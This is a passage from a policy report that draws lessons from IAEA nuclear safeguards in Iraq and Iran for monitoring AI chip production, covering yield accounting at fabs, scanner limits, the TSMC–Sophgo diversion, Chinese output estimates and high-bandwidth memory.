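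Reprocessing also shows why it helps that chips can be counted. In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA set the accounting goal at one significant quantity for plants that handle separate items, while the goal for plants that handle liquids, powders or gases depended partly on measurement error. Accounting in reprocessing is hardest from the time the fuel dissolves until the plutonium is in a sealed container. Wafers, dies and finished chips never go through such a phase. If an inspector finds ten units missing from a packaging plant, measurement error can't explain the difference, although the plant would need good records of the units it scrapped.

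Exact counting only helps with recorded chips. If an operator brought in unrecorded dies and shipped unrecorded chips, its records would still balance perfectly, as would those of a centrifuge plant enriching undeclared uranium.

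## Iraq and Iran: secret plants and centrifuge workshops

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme by leaving it out of the accounts. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards under the 1972 model, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Al Tuwaitha without noticing the programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers in Iraq, and its inspectors discovered several secret efforts to enrich uranium and work on the bomb itself.

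*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes how close Iraq's secret nuclear work was to its declared work. Al Tuwaitha had three declared facilities: two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium into forms suitable for enrichment and enriched it with magnets. Larger plants elsewhere in the country included two for magnetic enrichment and one for centrifuges. Inspectors had no routine access to the undeclared buildings or plants, and in the declared buildings they had routine access only to the strategic points.

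Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material, but it did not have to report everything it hid. It domestically produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate, a stage of processing that the 1972 text exempts from the full procedures. It also had workshops that machined magnet parts and made, balanced and tested centrifuges. These held no nuclear material, so the reporting rules did not cover them. Foreign suppliers did not have to tell the IAEA about the centrifuge parts and power supplies they sold to Iraq. Several large plants were still under construction, and Iraq had no firm duty to report them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

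### Why the 1972 model missed it

The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 thought getting nuclear material was the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they concentrated on detecting its removal from declared stocks. Rosenthal and colleagues think this part worked, since they know of no significant diversion under an NPT safeguards agreement. But the agreement also covers material that a state has not declared. The IAEA therefore had to check that declarations were complete, but it had few practical ways to do so.

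The IAEA's strongest tool was the special inspection, but diplomats came to see it as a confrontation, and the agency's head needed a compelling case before asking for one. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, whose government requested it to clear up what its predecessor had done.

Myron Kratzer, who represented the United States in the 1970 negotiations, blamed later practice more than the text. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005), a recorded discussion, he read out a statement from the committee's records in which the Japanese delegate said that inspectors who found a discrepancy could inspect more thoroughly, then add strategic points, and finally go anywhere at any time. Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reforms after Iraq, had tried to find out why these further steps never became routine and concluded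 that there was no answer. The 1970 bargain probably contributed, because governments that had fought for limits on inspection had little reason to encourage the exceptions. A chip agreement that reserved wider access for emergencies could lose that access through disuse in the same way.

Other governments knew more about Iraq than the inspectors did. At least one suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war, and several were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme. They did not give the IAEA this evidence. One reason may be that it did not identify particular sites the agency could ask to visit.

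### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board made some changes under its existing powers. In 1992 it required states to report new plants earlier, and in 1995 it accepted environmental sampling, including swipes, wherever inspectors already had access. Wider access required a new agreement, so a committee negotiated the model Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. The board approved it in May 1997. Each state decides whether to sign a protocol based on the model.

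| What Iraq exploited | Under the 1972 model | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings beside declared ones | Routine access to strategic points only | Access to every building on the site |
| Workshops for centrifuges and other equipment | No report, because they held no nuclear material | The state reports the location and scale of listed manufacturing, and inspectors can visit to settle a question |
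| Ore concentrate made at home | No report unless the state exported it | The state reports mines and mills, and inspectors can visit but do not check accounts |
| Equipment from abroad | No report | The exporting state reports listed items |
| Plants under construction | Report due 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Earlier report |

Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state cannot give them access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their needs another way, such as by letting them take samples nearby.

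Negotiators kept the new duties narrow to limit the cost and the burden on industry. The lists leave out dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The IAEA had once proposed collecting and verifying reports of both imports and exports, but the protocol requires routine reports only of exports and provides no systematic check on them. It also bars the agency from verifying the new information "mechanistically or systematically". A state with a centrifuge workshop therefore has to report where it is and roughly how much it makes, but the agency does not count the centrifuges made there.

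As of 30 June 2025, 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had protocols in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Another 47 states had some kind of safeguards agreement but no protocol.

### From the plant to the state

To understand Iraq's programme, inspectors had to connect what they found at laboratories, machine shops and unfinished plants across the country. The IAEA now tries to do this in advance through acquisition path analysis. Its analysts list the routes by which a particular state could obtain weapons material, such as taking spent fuel from a declared reactor and reprocessing it in a hidden plant. They then estimate how long each route would take, given the state's industry and expertise. For the hidden steps, they use a model undeclared facility with standard processing times,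 which experts from member states helped define.

Routes that take two years or less count as near term, and those that take five years or more count as long term. Short routes and those involving sensitive material get more inspection. The IAEA presents this as an application of sub-paragraph 6(c), the 1972 rule about concentrating on material close to weapons use. But the analysis also covers what a state could build, whereas the 1972 ceilings on inspection depended mostly on what its plants held.

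By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its revised method to 45 states. All of them had an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA had already concluded that they had no undeclared nuclear material. It was still adapting the method for harder cases. For almost all of the 45 states, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell, so the reform has mainly changed where inspectors look.

### Who finds secret sites

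*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case in the public record of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such safeguards agreements, and the IAEA did not detect them through its routine work.

Baker identified four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. None of the four investigations began mainly through the IAEA's own procedures. Intelligence agencies supplied all or most of the information that started the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the inspectors had the Security Council's special powers. Syria's case came particularly late, after Israel had bombed the building, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that it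 was very likely a reactor.

In North Korea, inspectors detected a false declaration by taking samples at a declared plant, but they needed outside help to know where to look next. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single run. The samples indicated several runs. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised sites that probably held the waste, and the IAEA asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea later left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

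Almost all of the four cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they provide little evidence of how well the protocol works. Baker found only one state, Iran, that had apparently pursued weapons under a protocol. Inspectors used their wider access there to take samples at three suspect sites and found processed uranium at all of them, though other governments had pointed out at least some of the locations. Baker called the protocol nearly untested against secret plants, and he could count only programmes that had become public.

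On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA concerned about an enrichment plant of unknown location in Isfahan* (2026), inspectors have still not seen the plant, and the IAEA knows neither exactly where it is nor whether it contains nuclear material. Even after a state declares a plant, then, inspectors can know almost as little about it as if it had been kept secret.

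Baker's finding about declared plants has also become less certain. No evidence has emerged that Iran diverted declared material, but the IAEA can no longer rule it out.

### Counting centrifuges in Iran

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, went further than the Additional Protocol and capped enrichment at 3.67%. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, an essay on AI governance, describes the aim as a "breakout time" of around a year, which is the time Iran would need to get a weapon once it decided to build one. Any such estimate depends on how many centrifuges a country has, so hidden ones would make it wrong.

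A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, and the agreement provided for monitoring the sources of both. Baker reports that the IAEA was to continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges, the stores for surplus machines, and the uranium mines and mills. Inspectors would use different measures at different sites, including counting and numbering items, seals, cameras, and daily visits. Iran also had to get approval through a UN commission for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Baker considered this import channel the only new kind of monitoring in the agreement, since the rest applied familiar methods more often or at more kinds of site. Apart from the Additional Protocol, the monitoring provisions were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

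Counting at the workshop makes it possible to draw up a balance for machines, much like the one for plutonium:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{made} - \text{installed} - \text{stored} - \text{scrapped}$$

Suppose a country starts with 1,000 centrifuges and inspectors see its workshops make 300 more. If they later find 900 installed, 250 in storage and 100 scrapped, 50 are missing. Serial numbers would show which 50. Seals and cameras on the storage area would show whether anyone removed centrifuges between visits. This count has no measurement error, unlike a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance.

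The United States withdrew from the agreement under President Trump. Iran then expanded its enrichment, reduced inspectors' access from 2021 and stopped applying its Additional Protocol. Inspectors could no longer follow production at the workshops, so they could not verify the figure for "made" in the balance. In the example, the country could declare that it had made 250 centrifuges instead of 300, and its figures would still add up. Inspectors who returned could count the machines they were shown but could not tell whether there were others.

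Company records, material purchases and workshop capacity might narrow the range, but the state under suspicion controls most of that evidence. An article from Georgia Tech notes more generally that renewed access won't necessarily reveal what happened during a gap. If cameras had kept recording and the state handed over intact footage, inspectors could recover part of the history, but not anything that went unrecorded.

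Inspectors continued to check the uranium itself for several more years. In April 2021, they verified that Iran had begun enriching to 60%. Until June 2025, the IAEA could report the size of Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but it had no comparable count of the centrifuges made since it could no longer monitor the workshops.

### After the strikes

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the Israeli attacks began, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), an Iranian outlet's Persian version of the agency's November 2026 report, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's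 foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November.

Access had partly recovered by 19 November, when Grossi said in a statement from the IAEA (2025) that inspectors had been to many of the undamaged facilities, though not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By the time of the November 2026 report, inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

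According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment. At 60%, the first stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". He was reporting that evidence was missing and did not accuse Iran of diverting anything.

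The board has also asked for regular reports on Iran's centrifuges. The gap in the centrifuge count matters more because uranium is also missing. By Boyer's figures, a hidden plant starting with uranium enriched to 54% could make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material with about a twelfth of the machines it would need to make it from power-reactor fuel in the same time.

Brundage concludes that good inspection does not settle a political conflict. He notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks, and it rules out normal monitoring under present conditions. This could make a chip agreement harder to negotiate. Baker had argued that governments would probably tolerate disclosing the locations of their data centres, since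 nearly all had disclosed their nuclear plants. After two rounds of strikes on declared nuclear sites, some governments may fear that disclosing their data centres would make them targets.

### The case for treating a chip as a centrifuge

Both Baker and Brundage compare keeping track of AI chips with keeping track of uranium. The comparison is natural, since both would involve national accounts and inspectors checking them, but a chip does a different job from uranium. Uranium ends up inside the bomb. A chip does not end up inside an AI model: it carries out the calculations that produce the model, and can then start on another. In that respect it is more like a centrifuge, a durable machine whose output depends on how many there are and how long they run:

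$$\text{work done} = \text{number of machines} \times \text{work rate of each} \times \text{running time}$$

The work centrifuges do is measured in separative work units (SWU), and the work chips do is measured in arithmetic operations. In this analogy, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, a trained model to enriched uranium, and a chip plant to a centrifuge workshop.

Missing centrifuges can keep enriching uranium, whereas missing plutonium can go into a bomb only once. The secret plant in Boyer's example would make nearly eight significant quantities in three years if its owner could keep supplying reactor-grade uranium. A limit on missing chips would likewise have to account for both the number of chips and how long they could run, because 1,000 chips running for a year do as much work as 12,000 of the same type running for a month.

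The IAEA has inspected enrichment plants for decades, but a centrifuge workshop holds no nuclear material, so the 1972 rule about sensitive stages does not cover it. The Additional Protocol requires a state only to report the workshop. The closest precedent for counting everything a chip plant makes is the Iran agreement, which covered one country, under heavy outside pressure, and held for only a few years. Supporters of chip monitoring can cite it as evidence that such counting is technically possible, but it is weaker evidence that many countries would accept the counting permanently.

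### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between centrifuges and AI chips is that centrifuges need uranium. If inspectors miss some centrifuges, they may still notice the uranium those machines need, which is why the Iran agreement required monitoring of uranium from the mine onward. AI chips run on data and electricity, and neither has international accounts like those for uranium. Inspectors might notice a large data centre from its power supply, but they could not draw up a material balance for it. If they missed some chip production, it would therefore be harder to make up for that later.

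Enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can pick up with a swipe long afterwards, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Trained models are also harder to count than enriched uranium, because anyone with access to a model can copy it, while the uranium stays in a limited number of cylinders. Brundage says some dangerous steps in AI might take hours or less, although he stresses that nobody knows. If so, inspectors who learned of missing chips after a month could be too late, whereas the same delay would still leave time to act against a country a year from a bomb.

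A secret centrifuge workshop is also suspicious in itself. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that Iraq's workshops were specialised enough that they would have revealed the programme if the IAEA had known about them. A chip plant has ordinary customers, so finding such a plant would prove much less.

In other respects, chips should be easier to monitor. Iraq spread its manufacturing over many sites, whereas Brundage points out that there is only one TSMC and one ASML. That advantage would shrink if somebody could build a hidden chip plant, and whether they could depends on how hard each production stage is to copy.

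A gap in chip records would also do less lasting damage than a gap in nuclear records, because chips fail or fall behind newer ones, while highly enriched uranium that goes missing today will still be usable in a bomb decades from now. Suppose inspectors lost access for three months to a packaging plant that could produce 100,000 AI chips a year. If they could not reconstruct its output, they would have to allow for up to 25,000 unregistered chips until chips of that generation no longer mattered.

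## Wafer fabrication

The fab that makes logic dies is the first candidate for the role that enrichment plays in nuclear safeguards. Every AI chip needs at least one such die, and TSMC alone does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Inspectors could count wafers exactly at such a fab, but counting the dies that work is harder.

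### How a fab makes dies

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer 300 mm across. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography machine called a scanner projects a mask's pattern onto one patch of the wafer, then moves to the next patch and repeats until it has covered the whole wafer. Other machines dissolve part of the film, etch or treat the material underneath, and strip off the remaining film. Each wafer goes through dozens of these rounds.

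The size of the patch limits the size of a die, to about 850 mm². A common rule of thumb gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer of diameter $d$, if each has area $A$:

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The second term allows for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. The formula gives about 60 dies per wafer for the largest possible die and about 143 for a 400 mm² die.

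Some of them will not work, because a speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die. The share that works is the yield. If defects fall at random with an average density $D$, then

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

so larger dies fail more often. In a report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI notes that the company went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 mm² in its 2026 chip, probably for this reason. If the larger die had a yield of 30%, the formula gives 48% for the smaller one on the same process.

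A process node is a generation of fabrication technology. Node names such as "3 nanometre" don't describe the physical size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch puts it at 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, and 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

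### Where AI dies come from

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes 2026 as the year all the main families of AI chips move to TSMC's 3 nm node. Older designs remain in production.

| Process | Manufacturer | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm family | TSMC | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, Google TPU v6, Amazon Trainium2 |
| 3 nm family | TSMC | Nvidia Rubin, AMD MI350, Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium3 |
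| 2 nm | TSMC | Compute dies of AMD's MI400 |
| 7 nm class | SMIC | Huawei Ascend 950 |

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026, according to supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Most of that capacity is at one complex, Fab 18 in southern Taiwan. If Anyone Builds It, a website that sets out a draft AI treaty, estimates that only two or three plants operate at the 5 nm node. Samsung and Intel are the alternatives outside China. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC's capacity shortage may push more customers towards these two companies, and Samsung has already won some of Tesla's chip programmes.

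AI chips used to be a small part of what these fabs made, but most of the wafers an inspector would now see in a 3 nm fab are for AI hardware. Epoch estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, or some 400,000 wafers. Chiam and colleagues put AI at just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures cover a single node and include the processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

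### An account for a fab

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each, produces 600,000 dies. If the true yield is 70% and the operator declares 68%, the fab makes 420,000 working dies that month but the operator declares only 408,000, leaving 12,000 undeclared.

| | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies printed | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 420,000 | 408,000 |
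| Rejects | 180,000 | 192,000 |

The operator has 12,000 working dies that appear in the records as scrap. An error of two percentage points in the declared yield would be hard to spot from the declaration alone, because yields change as engineers improve a process. Manufacturers also keep yields secret, so Epoch has to estimate them from outside the companies.

The 12,000 dies hidden in one month would be enough for 6,000 of the two-die chips that Nvidia now sells, given enough memory and a packaging plant. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would ban anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model, outside monitored sites. By Epoch's production figures, the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is equivalent to about four H100s, so five would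 break the limit and 6,000 would be more than a thousand times over it. Other agreements could set much looser limits, but a two-point gap would be large under most of them.

The remedy is to count the rejects and destroy them. Nuclear accountants can't do this with material unaccounted for, since plutonium stuck in a pipe is hard to measure, but all 600,000 dies still exist and each one either works or doesn't. If the operator must present 192,000 rejects and has only 180,000, the count will be 12,000 short. The operator could fill the gap with 12,000 good dies and hope to recover them later, but then one in 16 of the supposed rejects would work. By retesting 50 of them at random, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one working die.

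A manufacturer can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the die as a slower product, so the agreement would have to define what counts as scrap. Fabs also normally ship whole wafers, with a map showing which dies passed the electrical test, and the rejects are separated only when a packaging plant saws up the wafer. Inspectors therefore couldn't finish accounting for working dies at the fab and would need to follow the wafers and their maps to the packaging plant.

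### Masks, logs and electricity

Misreporting yield leaves the reported number of wafers correct. An operator could also process wafers without reporting them, and Baker distinguishes three ways of doing that: declared machines could process more wafers than the operator reports, a declared fab could contain undeclared machines, or the whole fab could be undeclared. The first two resemble the misuse of a declared enrichment plant.

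Inspectors could use the serial numbers that wafers normally carry to count blank wafers entering the fab and finished wafers leaving it. A wafer spends weeks or months in the fab, so the account must also include a large stock of half-finished wafers. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC moves some processing steps to other fabs to free up 3 nm capacity. Half-finished wafers would therefore cross the boundary of a material balance area drawn around a single building.

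Mask sets could show which design the fab was making. Each design needs its own set, so a log of every mask that entered a scanner would reveal a switch from one product to another. Masks are probably the closest equivalent in a fab to the pipework that inspectors check in a cascade hall. They also contain the customer's design, which the customer wants to keep secret, so inspectors could perhaps work from serial numbers and keep the masks under joint seal when they are not in use.

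The machines' logs would help reveal unrecorded wafers. If each wafer needs 50 exposures, 10,000 recorded wafers a month account for 500,000 exposures, and 200 secret wafers would add 10,000 that the recorded wafers don't explain. To hide them, the operator would have to falsify the records of many machines consistently, as a cheat would have had to do with the paper charts at Karlsruhe.

Electricity use is a cruder measure. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power systems. A meter on a single scanner might be informative, but one for the whole site would be less so, because fabs run their pumps and air filters around the clock whether or not they are full. The site's total would probably reveal a large undeclared production line but not 200 extra wafers.

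### What a count of scanners can limit

One stage further upstream, the industry is narrower still. The most advanced scanners use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength prints finer patterns, and only ASML makes them. If inspectors knew where every EUV scanner was, they could calculate the most that its owner could produce:

$$\text{wafers per month} \le \frac{\text{scanners} \times \text{exposures per hour} \times \text{hours of use}}{\text{EUV layers per wafer}}$$

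To use round numbers for illustration, a scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month makes 90,000 exposures. That is enough for 4,500 wafers of a chip with 20 EUV layers.

However, this limit is loose. With 15 layers, the same scanner could handle 6,000 wafers, and manufacturers do change the number of layers. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's second version of its 3 nm process uses far fewer EUV layers than the first. It is also not possible to tell what a fab is making from the number of machines it has. According to I/O Fund, TSMC says its nodes from 7 nm to 2 nm share about 85% to 90% of their tools, which is why it can convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm.

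A more serious problem is that a fab can reach advanced nodes without EUV. Older scanners use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which can't print such fine lines in one exposure. Multipatterning gets around this by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another. Each extra pass adds time and a chance of error. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that one common ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make 7 nm class chips, and probably denser ones if somebody subsidises the cost. US rules allow these scanners into China, even into some of SMIC's plants.

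EUV scanners, by contrast, are barred from China, even from factories that TSMC or Samsung own there, according to a January 2026 report reposted on SoylentNews. The report also mentions a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet produced a chip. Analysts cited in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026) think China will need at least ten years to match today's EUV machines. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

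A register of EUV scanners would give an upper bound on production at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, but almost no information about production in China. A register of DUV scanners would cover China as well as those three companies, but it would contain many more machines, most of them making ordinary chips.

### How many dies China makes

Published estimates of Chinese output vary widely, partly because they count different things. JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million of Huawei's two-die Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, about four times JP Morgan's 2025 figure.

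Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including existing stock. Epoch's median estimate for that year is 1.5 million finished Huawei chips, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. About 1.07 million of the Huawei chips would be the new Ascend 950, and the rest would be 910Cs, which depend on stockpiled and smuggled parts. JP Morgan counts dies in units of 700 mm². In those units, Epoch's 950s need about 1.2 million dies, so JP Morgan's and Epoch's estimates of new production differ by roughly a half.

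Yields are even less certain. In May 2025, Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that SMIC still got substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC, but gave no percentage.

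Estimates suggest that SMIC has far more capacity than Huawei's AI chips need. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to handle 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. At a 30% yield, Epoch's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,000 of those, or 7%. The supply of high-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit. If China's memory supply caught up, SMIC could make many times more AI dies without adding capacity, by reallocating wafers from other products. World Journal, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that China also aims to raise capacity to over 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025. Patel and colleagues put capacity at the end of 2025 higher, at 45,000.

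Inspectors with access to wafer counts and reject bins could settle most of these disagreements. Outside experts who lacked that access, but had strong commercial reasons to be accurate, gave estimates of one company's output that differed by a factor of four.

### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

The United States has restricted Huawei's supply of chips since 2020, and the restrictions apply to TSMC because it uses American technology. Huawei still got TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million, all suitable for the Ascend 910B or 910C. At about 80 dies per wafer, that is at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC shipped nearly 4.5 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), so the Sophgo orders would not have stood out by size.

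TSMC dies were found in finished Huawei 910B processors, and the affair became public in late 2024, according to Tweakers, a Dutch site relaying Reuters. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyze them, also found them in the 910C, Particle News reports. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC, which could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters' sources.

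By then Huawei had the dies. Patel and colleagues think its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them, and in Epoch's model the stock runs out only in 2026. Patel and colleagues also believe Huawei still gets networking chips and data-centre processors made at TSMC through shell companies, though they present this as their own conclusion.

A material balance at the fab would not have caught any of this. TSMC had no need to hide a wafer or misstate a yield, because it was filling an order from a customer on its books. The false statement was about who would end up with the dies. Nuclear inspectors can check for this when the shipping and receiving plants are both under safeguards, by comparing what one shipped with what the other received. A chip agreement would need the same check at the plant where the dies go next, and a way to identify who is behind each customer.

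American policy has meanwhile moved the burden of checking onto manufacturers. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a fab must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and above a certain transistor count, is a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer attests otherwise. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers based in China and some other countries can no longer overturn the presumption unless they have approval themselves. Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (2026) explains that fabs can no longer simply accept the customer's specifications. TSMC has reportedly held back some shipments while it checks, but has not confirmed this.

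### Could somebody build a secret fab?

Writers on AI agreements mostly doubt that frontier AI chips could be made in secret, at least for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build and suggests that international rules plus protection for whistleblowers might be enough to detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that a secret fab can't make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds it unlikely that a new manufacturing method will soon remove the need for huge fabs, since new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

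Even a small fabrication line is hard to build because it needs nearly every type of machine that a large one has, along with clean rooms, very pure chemicals, and engineers who have run such a process before. It also needs somewhere to package the dies and a supply of memory. Volume adds little to the difficulty because, at a 30% yield, 100,000 chips like the Ascend 950 would need fewer than 400 wafers a month, which is closer to the output of a research line than that of a factory.

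Huawei's experience shows how much effort this takes even with government support and no need for full secrecy. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and set up its own toolmaker to copy foreign machines. As of September 2025, it still relied on SMIC for all high-volume production. Outside analysts could follow the construction of its plants but had more trouble working out who owned them, because Huawei operates through a network of shell companies. In 2026, Tom's Hardware still described the ownership of two new fabs as unclear. A state that wanted to make undeclared AI dies would probably do better to disguise the purpose of a visible fab than to hide the building.

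Baker would look for a secret fab through satellite images and unexplained purchases of chipmaking machines and materials. Purchases of the main machines are fairly easy to watch because few companies make them, but ordinary parts are harder to track. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for SMIC to get 884 items without the necessary US licence, including flowmeters and pressure sensors. The items came from suppliers already inside China, so nothing crossed a border. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) says that Exyte reported the violations itself.

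Koopmanschap and Barten add that the protection will weaken. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, fewer or simpler chips will be enough, and a smaller fab could make them. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, because at any given level of computing power a fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplies.

### The six questions

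1. Must every AI chip pass through it? Yes, as nobody has another way to make a logic die. Dies already in storage are an exception, and Huawei's stock lasted for well over a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo.

2. How few sites are there? At present only a handful of complexes, but the number is growing. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC is building 20 new fabs, 13 of them in Taiwan. Inspectors would also have to cover fabs at older nodes, down to at least the 7 nm class, because Huawei's chips come from there.

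3. Can the output be counted? Wafers can, exactly. Working dies can only if inspectors also control the rejects, which takes them into the packaging plant.

4. How close is it to a usable chip? Epoch's model puts fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, with packaging about eight weeks before. By the nuclear yardstick, that puts a wafer between separated plutonium and low-enriched uranium. Its owner would also need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging plant, and could be short of both.

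5. How hard is it to copy in secret? Very hard, and probably harder than an enrichment plant, since Iran secretly built plants that used centrifuges and Iraq secretly built plants that used magnets. A disguised fab, or a disguised customer at an honest one, is the more likely route.

6. Can controlled products be told from exempt ones? To some extent. A wafer with 60 huge dies looks nothing like one with several hundred phone processors, and masks identify the design. The line gets harder to draw as designers split their chips into smaller dies. The new US presumption errs on the side of caution, and by one account in Nikkei Asia it has also caught processors for phones and self-driving cars.

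## High-bandwidth memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Chinese AI chip production more than the supply of logic dies does. Only three companies outside China make HBM, and finished stacks are easier to count than working logic dies. These are good reasons to monitor it. The main weakness of monitoring HBM is that a designer can leave it out of a chip, as Huawei has probably done in about half of the AI chips it is making in 2026.

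### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A memory fab prints DRAM dies on wafers much as a logic fab prints processors. For HBM, additional machines etch deep, narrow holes in the silicon and fill them with copper. The resulting wires, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between layers. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a supporting carrier, grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies. It then stacks the dies, often eight or twelve, on a base die that connects the stack to the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.

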